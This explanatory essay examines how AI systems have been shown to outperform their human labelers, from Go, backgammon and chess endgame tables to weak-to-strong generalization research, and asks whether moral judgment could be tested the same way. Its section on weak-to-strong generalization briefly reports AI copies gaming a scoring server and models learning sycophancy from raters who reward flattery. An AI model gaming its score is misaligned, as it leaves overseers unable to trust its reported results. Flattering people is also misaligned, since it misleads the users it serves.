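# How AI systems were shown to judge better than their human labelers, and whether moral judgment can be tested the same way

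## What it means to judge better than the people who labeled the data

Many AI systems learn a task from human judgments, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, a master's move in a board game or a user's report that an email is spam. Developers then score the systems against more judgments of the same kind. A system judges better than the people who labeled its data when it reaches the right answer more often than they do. Researchers have claimed this for programs that play board games, read medical images and answer questions about text, and some of the claims have held up. Whether a similar claim about moral judgment could hold up depends a good deal on how people settled the earlier ones.

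The 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a winner of several world championships, shows the difficulty. AlphaGo won the first game, in Seoul on March 9, when Lee resigned after 186 moves. Kim Seong-ryong, a commentator of the top professional rank (9 dan), said the program had stayed coolheaded after "obvious mistakes that many top-class professionals said were critical" (The Korea Times, 2016). Another article in The Korea Times described commentators who could not explain why AlphaGo had made the moves. In the second game, commentators also took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, but Google DeepMind (2026) now describes it as decisive.

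If a researcher had scored AlphaGo that evening against the opinions of those professionals, every disputed move would have counted as an error, whether it was good or bad. The basic problem with using expert opinion as the answer key is that a program loses a mark each time it improves on the experts' judgment.

Lee blamed the defeat on his own mistakes early in the game, and strong players often win despite a bad move, so the win alone does not show that the professionals were wrong about those particular moves. Deciding who was right requires looking at the disputed moves themselves.

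### Labels, ground truth and verdicts

A *label* is a human judgment attached to a case (a move, a scan, a moral scenario) that developers use to train or score a model. A *labeler* is a person who supplies labels, knowingly or not. Labelers include crowdworkers and experts whose recorded decisions a model learns from, such as grandmasters whose games are in a training set. *Ground truth* is the fact a judgment is about, as distinct from anyone's opinion of it, such as whether a tumor is malignant or whether White can force a win in a chess position.

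A *reference standard* is whatever a study treats as the right answer when it scores people and models. In medicine, the term means the best available test for a condition in a given group of patients, though such a test is rarely perfectly accurate (White, Langendam and colleagues, *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*). Machine-learning papers often use a less careful term for their labels, "ground truth". *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found errors in the answer keys of popular tests of language understanding. One item gives a passage explaining that shower gel works about as well as shampoo, asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and has "true" as the correct answer, so a model that reads the passage properly loses the mark.

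Labels can be wrong because of noise or bias. *Noise* is variation between judgments of the same case, as when two doctors read a scan differently, or one doctor reads it differently when tired. *Bias* is error in the same direction across judges. Adding labelers reduces the effect of noise because their errors tend to cancel out, but it does not reduce bias.

Backgammon has a good example of an error shared by experts. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) recounts that for about thirty years nearly all experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. In 1992 a magazine published an analysis by TD-Gammon, Tesauro's neural network, which had learned the game by playing against itself. The analysis favored a different move, the split. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and within three years slotting had virtually disappeared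 from competition. If experts had been polled in 1985, almost all of them would have chosen slotting, which almost all of them later dropped.

A *verdict* is a result that settles a dispute between judges, such as a proof, a won game or a biopsy. In backgammon it usually comes from a rollout, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end several thousand times with fresh dice and compares the results. Tesauro describes one such dispute from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended playing two of the four moves differently. A rollout by TD-Gammon put the program's choice ahead by nearly a tenth of a point per game, and most experts accepted the result.

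TD-Gammon played both sides of that rollout, so the rollout was only partly an *independent check*, meaning a way to learn who was right that does not rely on the judgment of either side. The dice and the rules determine who wins each trial game, but the program picks the moves, and if it plays one kind of position badly, the results will be biased against the option that leads there. Tesauro acknowledges this concern and answers that rollouts had proved reliable for most ordinary positions even with a program of intermediate strength. The tournament results of the players who adopted the split are more independent evidence, but weaker, because these were top players who might have won anyway.

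### What agreement with the labels measures

Take a task with yes-or-no answers. The labels are right 85% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to err on a case where the label is wrong than on any other. With only two possible answers, model and label agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 0.815

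The model's score is therefore 81.5%, below the accuracy of the labels themselves. The same sum for some other judges gives this:

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 85% |
| Model with independent errors | 95% | 81.5% |
| Model that repeats two-thirds of the labels' errors and makes no others | 90% | 95% |
| Exact copy of the labels, errors included | 85% | 100% |
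| Second labeler, as good as the first, with independent errors | 85% | 74.5% |

A perfect judge would score 85%, and the two judges that score higher do so only because they share some of the labels' errors. Medical researchers know this limit well. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* points out that comparing a new device with an imperfect reference limits the device's measured accuracy to that of the reference, which is a particular problem when the device is supposed to be far better. For the same reason, *Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* ranks agreement between an old and a new test as the lowest level of evidence, and warns that agreement may be low when the new test is thought to be better.

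A model's accuracy can be calculated from its agreement with the labels if the labelers' error rate is known and the model's errors are independent of theirs, as Lam and Stork (2003) assume in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*. In the yes-or-no case, the model's accuracy is (*A* + *l* − 1) / (2*l* − 1), where *A* is the agreement and *l* is the accuracy of the labels. For the example, this gives (0.815 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.95. But measuring *l* requires a source better than the labels, and independence is a strong assumption for a model that learned from the same labelers. Without independence, 81.5% agreement is consistent with any true accuracy from 66.5% (the model repeats every error in the labels and adds its own) to 96.5% (it repeats none).

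Some models have been more accurate than the labels they learned from. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from user feedback or outside reviewers had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source.

### Three claims that share one word

Strictly, *superhuman* means better than the best available human judges for a stated task, measure and set of conditions. In practice, people call a model superhuman when it beats the average labeler, the best labeler, or the labelers' combined answers, usually taken by majority vote. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

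Suppose again that each labeler is right 85% of the time and that they err independently. A majority vote of three is then right 93.9% of the time, and a vote of five 97.3%. The model with 95% accuracy beats each labeler and the vote of three, but loses to the vote of five. When labelers differ in skill, the best one can be harder to beat than the vote. If one labeler is right 97% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority of the three is right only about 90% of the time.

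In chess, IBM's Deep Blue was compared with the best human player, Garry Kasparov. Declerck and colleagues contrast this with SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the five leading systems beat the human score in six. The human score was an average of individual results on one task and a majority vote on most of the others. On one task the crowdworkers earned $3.60 an hour, and on another the humans answered only 3% of the questions given to the systems. Beating this baseline is something of an achievement, but it is weak evidence of how the systems compare with the best human readers.

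Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to test the weakest of these claims, that a model beats the average labeler, without knowing any right answers. If one labeler being right makes it no less likely that another is right, then two labelers are both right, and so agree, at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The square root of the average agreement between pairs of labelers is therefore an approximate upper bound on the average labeler's accuracy. The model's rate of agreement with the combined labels is a lower bound on its own accuracy, provided that where the combined labels are wrong, the model picks the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the model's lower bound is above the labelers' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average labeler.

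Any two of the five labelers in the example above agree 74.5% of the time, so the ceiling is √0.745, or 86.3%. The model agrees with their majority vote 92.6% of the time, which is above the ceiling, so it passes. The test correctly concludes that the model is better than a single labeler, since each labeler is actually right 85% of the time and the model 95%. However, the method cannot detect that the majority vote of all five is still more accurate than the model.

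Xu and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The ceiling on the average labeler's accuracy was 87.9%. A model called SemBERT reached 91.9%, so they were more than 99.9% confident that it was more accurate than the average labeler. On a task that grades the sentiment of a text in five steps, the best model reached 59.1% against a ceiling of 66%, which doesn't show whether it was better or worse than the average labeler.

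The method's validity depends mostly on the proviso about the model's errors. A model that exactly copied the combined labels would agree with them 100% of the time, so the method would give it a perfect score even though it repeated every error in the labels. A model that has learned a bias its labelers share also fails the proviso, but the failure is harder to see. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small number of true answers to test the assumptions. They could get true answers for pictures of colored shapes because a computer had counted the shapes, but many tasks have no comparable source.

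### Being better and being known to be better

A model can judge better than any human before anyone has good grounds to believe that it does. Late in that first game in Seoul, the commentator Michael Redmond, also a 9 dan, called the position "very close". Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, whose team could see AlphaGo's evaluation of the game, was shaking his head. Hassabis was right, but until Lee resigned, the case for believing him rested on that evaluation.

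In checkers, a similarly favorable computer evaluation turned out to be wrong. In 1990 the program Chinook played its tenth move in a game against Marion Tinsley, who lost seven games in the last forty-five years of his life. Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that". Jonathan Schaeffer, who was moving the pieces for the program, recalls in *Marion Tinsley* (1996) thinking of its twenty-move search and the advantage it had found. A few moves later the program's evaluation fell to equality, then turned against Chinook, and eventually the team resigned. By Schaeffer's account, Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to find that the tenth move lost. At the moment of disagreement, both this game and the one in Seoul had an expert on one side and a favorable computer evaluation on the other, and an observer could not have told that the program was right in Seoul and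 wrong against Tinsley.

Medicine has a procedure for this situation. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, advise researchers to look at the cases where the new test and the current standard disagree, and to settle them with a "fair umpire". The umpire can make mistakes, but it must not favor either test. It can be another test, or what later happens to the patient. Applied more widely, the procedure goes like this:

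1. Find the disputed cases. In 2,000 cases from the yes-or-no example, the model and the labels disagree on 370. The model is right on 285 of these and the labels on 85, and that difference of 200 is the whole ten-point gap in accuracy. The cases on which they agree contribute nothing to it.
2. Find a verdict that is independent of both sides. An umpire that is right 80% of the time, whichever side is right, would decide 245 of the 370 disputes for the model. That understates the model's lead but puts the right side ahead.
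3. Check that the verdict covers those cases. Poker players regard the "donk bet" (calling to end one round, then betting to open the next) as weak, yet the program Pluribus made it far more often than the professionals it defeated, as Carnegie Mellon University reports. Its winnings are a verdict on its strategy as a whole and leave open whether that bet helped.
4. Look for the ways the verdict misleads. A rollout can lean toward the program that plays it, and a second panel of experts may share the bias of the first.

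Games are the easiest place to do this. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied what experts can learn from a machine, and used chess partly because ground truth is much easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Moral judgment is the hard case because no agreed result settles a moral disagreement the way a biopsy or the end of a game settles other disputes, and people disagree about whether one could. Without such a result, a model that disagrees with its labelers on a moral question may be right or wrong, and its agreement score is the same either way.

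## How a model can come to exceed its labels

Developers usually train a model to reproduce its labels, but researchers have shown three ways a model can become more accurate than those labels. Training can average out the labelers' random mistakes, or it can bring out something the model had already learned from other data. Developers can also drop the labels and train the model on outcomes instead.

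### Canceling noise

Suppose three labelers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority answer is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such labelers, it is right 92.2% of the time.

Now suppose the labelers share a misconception that makes them all wrong on the same 20% of cases. On the other 80%, their errors are independent and each labeler is right 87.5% of the time, which keeps each one's overall accuracy at 70% (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7).

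| Labelers voting | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, with the shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

Adding more votes from the labelers with the misconception can't raise accuracy above 80%, because they are all wrong on the affected cases. They also look more reliable than the independent labelers, since any two of them agree on 82.5% of cases, compared with 58% for the independent labelers. A developer who chose labelers by how well they agree would therefore choose the group whose combined votes have the lower maximum accuracy.

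A model can do this averaging even if only one randomly chosen person labels each training case. The model cannot predict who will make a mistake on which case, so its best guess is the answer that most labelers give to cases of that kind.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) measured the effect in clinical psychologists. The psychologist Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinicians to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. The patients' records gave a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 MMPI scores to that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared how well the clinician's ratings and the formula's ratings correlated with the diagnoses.

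The typical clinician's correlation was 0.28 and the typical formula's was 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the clinician they imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the formulas still did better. In one of the seven groups of patients, however, the typical clinician clearly beat the formula.

A formula gains because it applies the clinician's weights in the same way every time, which a tired or distracted person does not. It loses any sound judgment that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. The difference in correlation between formula and clinician is

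*G* · *R*ₑ · (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₛ is the correlation between the formula and the clinician's ratings, and *R*ₑ is the correlation between the best possible weighted sum and the diagnoses. *G* is the correlation between the formula and that best sum, and *C* is the correlation between what each leaves unexplained. With the average values in the study (*G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77, *C* = 0.08), consistency adds about 0.072 and the lost subtlety subtracts about 0.046.

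Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than the typical formula, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This fits the idea that the formulas' advantage came from removing noise, since averaging 29 people had already removed most of it. The best single clinician reached 0.39, so the typical formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated but less accurate than the best one. Goldberg also quotes a warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that "if the judges have common misconceptions" about some piece of information, a formula built from their judgments will misuse it too.

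In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in chess. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to continue the written records of games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models did not see the board and were not told the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

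They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the humans in its data would. Near zero, it almost always plays the likeliest move. If 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders, the model finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Near zero it finds that move almost every time, because lowering the temperature amounts to taking a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of its experts if each expert is equally likely to have labeled any given position, because its average result is then the average of theirs.

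Most of the benefit came from a few positions. The lower temperature raised the 1000-limit model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly but sometimes blunder.

The model limited to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were too uniform. In the common positions they could check, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose, so there was less scatter to remove. A vote can also make play worse. If 45% of players in the example fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model at temperature 1 still plays the best move 40% of the time, while a model at a temperature near zero falls into the trap every time. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors and say it is not evidence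 that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Drawing on what the model already learned

A language model learns from a vast amount of text before anyone trains it on a particular set of labels. The labels may then do little more than show the model which task to do, and it may do that task better than the labelers can.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a weak model in the place of the human labelers. They trained the weak model on correct answers, then used its predictions, errors included, as labels for a stronger one. They also trained the stronger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

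performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In an image-recognition test, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 42% of the gap.

Across 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their teacher's performance and what they could achieve when trained on correct labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the training also reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label. On chess puzzles, students trained by the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

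The students' accuracy depended on the kind of errors in the labels as well as the number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained students on two sets of labels that were equally accurate. Students became substantially more accurate than the labels when the errors were random. They barely improved when the errors came from a teacher they could imitate exactly, and they agreed with that teacher more often than it was right. In the main language experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did. But the teachers in those experiments were small models, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at imitating people.

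Four of the 22 datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios and statements. One of its tasks is to judge whether an excuse is valid in a given situation. The "ground truth" for each question is a human judgment recorded in the dataset. A student that beats its teacher on this task matches the human labels more often, and its ceiling is a model trained on those labels, so the experiment could not have shown moral judgment better than the labelers'. The chatbot task has a similar limit, because its correct answers were labelers' preferences. The paper's charts also number the datasets instead of naming them, so a reader cannot pick out the results on ethics.

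Later research has improved the scores, but systematic errors remain a problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and to training that fits the student too closely to the teacher's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students still score below models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when new cases differ from the training data. It proposes learning which labels to trust. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives an example of an error that students pick up: sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. If raters reward flattery, a student can predict many of their labels with a simple rule that favors flattery.

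The highest score came from AI systems working as researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which two people spent seven days on four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production. The copies could submit their attempts to a server for scoring, and nobody could set up such a server for a question without known answers. In its technical report, Anthropic limits its claim to "outcome-gradable problems" and adds that the copies sometimes gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated.

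Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without the labels altogether. Their method looks for a set of answers that fit together by the model's own lights:

1. Give random labels to a few cases, usually eight.
2. Pick another case and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given all the other labels.
3. Fix contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked correct.
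4. Score the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from the rest, minus a penalty for contradictions. Keep a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.
5. Repeat, then train the model on the finished labels.

On a test of common misconceptions, this method reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct answers. The model beat people most clearly at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time, while five annotators were right 60% of the time. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answer key did not depend on the annotators.

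Wen and colleagues also report that their method beat human labels, 68.0% to 65.5%, on a task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The correct answer was the majority view of four people, while the human labels used for training came from one person per case. The method got better at predicting what most people would choose, which doesn't show that it chooses better than they do.

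The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance. It can also find the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a prompt asked for labels of sexually explicit comments, but all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which such methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the truth. Whether a model meets that condition on moral questions is in dispute. A model that has absorbed a widespread moral mistake from human writing could give answers that are consistent with one another and with the mistake.

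### Replacing the labels with outcomes

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind compared learning from people with learning from results. They trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large set of human games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules, started with random play, and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days.

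In each position of those games, a search guided by the network ran 1,600 simulated continuations and usually found a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. Training then moved the network's move choices closer to those of the search, and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network guided the next round of searches. The other network was trained with almost the same formula, but with the human's move in place of the search's move and much less weight on who won.

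The human-trained network predicted professional players' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero, with 54.3% right against 49.0%, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Choosing the network that agreed more with professional moves would therefore have meant choosing the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who won professional games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207, according to the paper's table of results (a sentence in the text has this the other way round).

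A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-built features, so the match does not show how much of the difference came from the human data. DeepMind (2017) described the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The method still depended on the rules of Go, which determined the correct result of every game with very little computation. In other fields, outcomes are scarcer and take longer to obtain, even where developers can use them, for example by training a model on patients' own reports of pain instead of doctors' gradings.

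### When the labelers share a bias

If the labelers are all wrong on the same 20% of cases, as in the earlier example, averaging corrects none of those errors, whether by a vote, a fitted formula or a low temperature. A model's earlier training could correct some of them if its other data point to the right answer and the misconception is not too easy to learn from the labels. There is much less reason to expect this when the other data come from people with the same misconception.

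Training on outcomes keeps out the labelers' bias because it doesn't use their labels. This let TD-Gammon drop the slotting play that nearly every backgammon expert had favored. But the outcome has to measure the right thing. If a hospital trained a model on treatment costs as a stand-in for how ill patients were, it would replace the doctors' bias with whatever bias affects who gets expensive care.

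In each of these experiments, the researchers could detect the gain only because they had an answer key separate from the training labels. Zhang and colleagues and Silver and colleagues had the results of games, and Wen and colleagues had the bloggers' own statements. Goldberg had the recorded diagnoses, which were a weaker key because clinicians had made them too and may have shared some of the raters' misconceptions. Without the diagnoses, he would have had 29 formulas that disagreed with 29 clinicians and no way to tell which were more accurate.

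Developers could already average out the noise in moral labels. They can measure that noise without an answer key by asking people the same question twice. They could also try to draw out moral knowledge from a model's earlier training, but they would have no separate answer key to check the result against. Training on outcomes would avoid the labelers' bias, but it would need a moral counterpart to winning a game.

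## Settling a dispute by complete solution: chess endgames

Programmers have computed the result of perfect play by both sides for every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. These positions belong to the endgame, the last phase of a game, when few pieces are left. An *endgame tablebase*, or table for short, lists all these results for a given set of pieces, and the results don't depend on expert judgment. Chess writers had published verdicts on many of the same endings for centuries before the first tables, so anyone can now check those verdicts against the tables.

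### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers build the tables by *retrograde analysis*, which starts from finished games and works backwards. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, credits the method to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who described it in 1965. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, better known for the Unix operating system, later used it to solve the ending of queen against rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells Thompson's own explanation. With White holding the queen, it goes roughly like this:

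1. List every legal position with these pieces. Thompson's program found 1.9 million.
2. Mark with a 0 every position in which Black is already checkmated.
3. Mark with a 1 every position in which White has at least one move leading to a 0.
4. Mark with a 2 every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with rising numbers until a full round adds no new marks.
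6. Do the same for Black's wins. A position that neither side can win is a draw.

A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so programmers solve the smaller endings first. They can then treat a capture that leads to a won ending as they treat checkmate.

Suppose Black's king is on c8 and White has just moved the king to c6. Black can move only to b8 or d8, and White then mates with the queen on b7 or d7. Both checkmated positions get a 0, and the positions just before them get a 1. The original position, with Black's king on c8, gets a 2 because both of Black's moves lead to a position with a 1.

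Stiller writes the rule in terms of sets. Let *V*ᵢ be the set of positions, with White to move, in which White can force a win within *i* moves. Then

*V*ᵢ₊₁ = the positions in which some White move leaves Black with only replies that lead into *V*ᵢ

(Checkmate counts as leaving Black with no way out, but stalemate does not.) The program computes *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on until a set equals the one before it, which must happen eventually because the number of positions is finite.

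The result is a proof that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of chess. White has a forced win from every marked position, and the table contains every step of it. The draws are proven too. If Black is to move in an unmarked position, at least one move leads to another unmarked position, since otherwise the program would have marked the current one. If White is to move, no move leads to a marked position. Black can therefore stay in unmarked positions forever and never be mated.

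An endgame table is a more independent check than TD-Gammon's backgammon rollouts, because retrograde analysis tries every move and so doesn't rely on a player whose weaknesses could affect the result.

The program can still have a bug, but as with a machine-checked mathematical proof, a second program can check that each entry in the finished table is consistent with the entries one move away. When researchers later recomputed Thompson's and Stiller's endings, their results matched the earlier ones with two exceptions. The tables ignore castling, which is hardly ever possible with so few pieces.

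### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defense for a knight against two bishops. Black, the defender, puts the knight on b7, one square diagonally in from the corner, and keeps the king beside it. They believed the bishops could not break up this arrangement, so Black could draw by reaching it. Chess manuals repeated this claim for more than a century.

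In 1972, most players still considered the ending a draw, but according to Stiller, the endgame expert John Roycroft called it "controversial or unknown".

Thompson's table settled the dispute in 1983 by showing that the two bishops win, except in positions where Black has an immediate way out, such as winning a bishop. Capturing the knight safely or giving mate can take up to 66 moves. White can drive Black out of the Kling and Horwitz position, though Black may then try to set it up again in another corner. Stiller cites an independent computer analysis, published in 1984, that also showed Kling and Horwitz were wrong.

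The mistake could last because a player who maneuvered for thirty moves without visible progress had some reason to think that no progress was possible. Tournament rules also allowed a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so games that did reach the ending could finish as draws and seem to confirm the books.

A program scored against the manuals in 1980 would have lost a mark for correctly judging the Kling and Horwitz position to be a win. Consulting more manuals wouldn't have helped, because they shared the error.

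Stiller notes that even after the result was known, people found it quite difficult to understand how the stronger side wins in the endings where Thompson had overturned the accepted theory.

### Verdicts overturned and verdicts confirmed

The manuals were wrong about several endings, including two bishops against a knight. Here are some of the corrections, and two cases in which the tables confirmed what analysts had worked out by hand. Each length is the most moves the stronger side can need to mate or win decisive material.

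| Ending | Verdict before the tables | Result from the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Queen against two bishops | Draw (Salvio, 1634; Lolli, 1763) | Win in up to 71 moves |
| Two bishops against knight | Draw from the Kling and Horwitz position (1851) | Win in up to 66 moves |
| Rook and bishop against two knights | Draw, according to most standard works | Win in up to 223 moves |
| Queen and bishop against two rooks | Draw | Win in up to 85 moves |
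| Rook and bishop against rook | Some wins need more than fifty moves (Crosskill, 1864) | Confirmed: up to 59 moves |
| Two knights against pawn | Some wins need more than fifty moves (Troitzky, 1934) | Confirmed: up to 115 moves |

Around 1900 Friedrich Amelung, a chess columnist in Riga, closely studied the ending of rook and bishop against two knights and concluded that the side with the knights was lost. Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote in a 1940 work on endings that this claim "seems to be untrue". Most other standard works also held that the ending was not generally a win for the rook and bishop, and chess writers largely forgot Amelung's analysis.

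Stiller used a computer with 65,536 processors to solve the ending, which involved about 6.2 billion positions. White wins in 96% of them. Stiller warns that this kind of percentage is inflated, because in a random position the side to move can often take a piece. But he found that White also wins from normal starting positions, as Amelung had said.

Before the table was computed, Amelung was one analyst contradicting a stronger player and most of the reference books. A reader in 1940 would have had better reason to side with Euwe, but would have been wrong. Nor could readers rely on an analyst just because he had correctly doubted an accepted verdict. In the same year that Roycroft rightly questioned the verdict on two bishops against a knight, he wrongly described rook and bishop against two knights as "known to be a draw".

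Experts who replayed the wins that Stiller found could see no plan until near the end, when Black's king had reached the edge of the board. Silver (2018), in *Endgame tablebases*, describes an experiment that Friedel tried on Garry Kasparov's training team. Friedel showed the team two positions from the ending. To get from one to the other, White had to play 28 moves in a row that were each the only move that kept the win. The team only had to say which position came first, and they couldn't. Kasparov said the two looked completely equivalent.

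Players have learned some simpler endings from the tables, much as grandmasters have since learned from AlphaZero. Friedel recalls that Peter Leko, visiting him at fourteen, was sure he could win with a queen against a rook but failed against the computer. Leko worked out the method in bed that night and won with flawless play the next morning. In other cases, a player's explanation of a position is a rough check on the verdict, but a 223-move win has no such explanation, so the only reason to believe the result is the method that produced it.

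The tables have also confirmed human analysis in harder cases than the two above. In queen against rook, players had known for more than two hundred years about a position in which the rook keeps giving check. White can escape the checks only by losing the queen or by leaving Black with no legal move, which is a draw. Thompson's table confirms this. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, only one move would have held the draw for Black, a bishop move to the corner. According to Lichess' *Op1*, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and a table has now confirmed it.

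Chess writers remember the overturned verdicts best, so the list above is a selection and can't be used to estimate how often the manuals were wrong. That would require looking up a random sample of published verdicts.

### The fifty-move rule

A win that takes 223 moves is usually a draw in a tournament, because the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The rule stops people from playing on forever in positions they cannot win. Ruy López introduced it in a book of 1561, and players later assumed that fifty moves were enough to win any winnable ending.

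Analysts such as Crosskill and Troitzky showed that this was false, and the international chess federation, FIDE, began to make exceptions. In 1928 it allowed twice as many moves as an ending was thought to need. Rook and bishop against rook got 132 moves because analysts believed the longest win took 66. The true figure is 59, so the 132-move limit was based on a human error.

Thompson's tables revealed more long wins in the 1980s. By the end of that decade FIDE was allowing 75 moves in six listed endings, including a queen against two bishops and two bishops against a knight. Researchers kept finding wins that needed even more moves. In 1992 FIDE restored the fifty-move limit for all endings.

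A table therefore has to come with a statement of the rules it assumes. The Syzygy tables, which most engines now use, have five possible results for the side to move, as Silver explains:

- a win that the fifty-move rule cannot prevent
- a win that the opponent can turn into a draw by claiming under the rule
- a draw
- a loss that the player can turn into a draw by claiming under the rule
- a loss that the rule cannot prevent

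The second and fourth results are wins or draws, depending on the rules. In correspondence chess, where players send their moves over weeks or months, a player can claim the table result in any position with up to seven pieces, and the fifty-move rule does not apply. A position can therefore be a win in correspondence chess but a draw over the board.

Kling and Horwitz had claimed that the bishops could not force a win at all, which is false under any move limit. But someone who said in 1995 that the hardest positions of the ending were draws in tournament play would have been right. Settling the dispute required deciding which of these two claims was at issue.

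Retrograde analysis can determine the consequences of either rule, but not which rule chess should have. FIDE decided that by weighing considerations such as the length of games and the interests of a tired defender against letting a forced win count.

A table also gives only the result of perfect play. Thompson told Friedel that in a drawn position his program made no attempt to win and might give away its queen for a rook, since the result would still be a draw. That move is correct by the table but terrible against a human who could make a mistake, and players usually also want to know which moves are good against such an opponent.

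### How far the tables reach

Programmers had solved all endings with up to six pieces by 2005. The seven-piece Syzygy tables, which cover about 420 trillion positions, followed in 2018 after five months of computing (Lichess, *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*). In the longest line, the defender holds out for 517 moves by each side.

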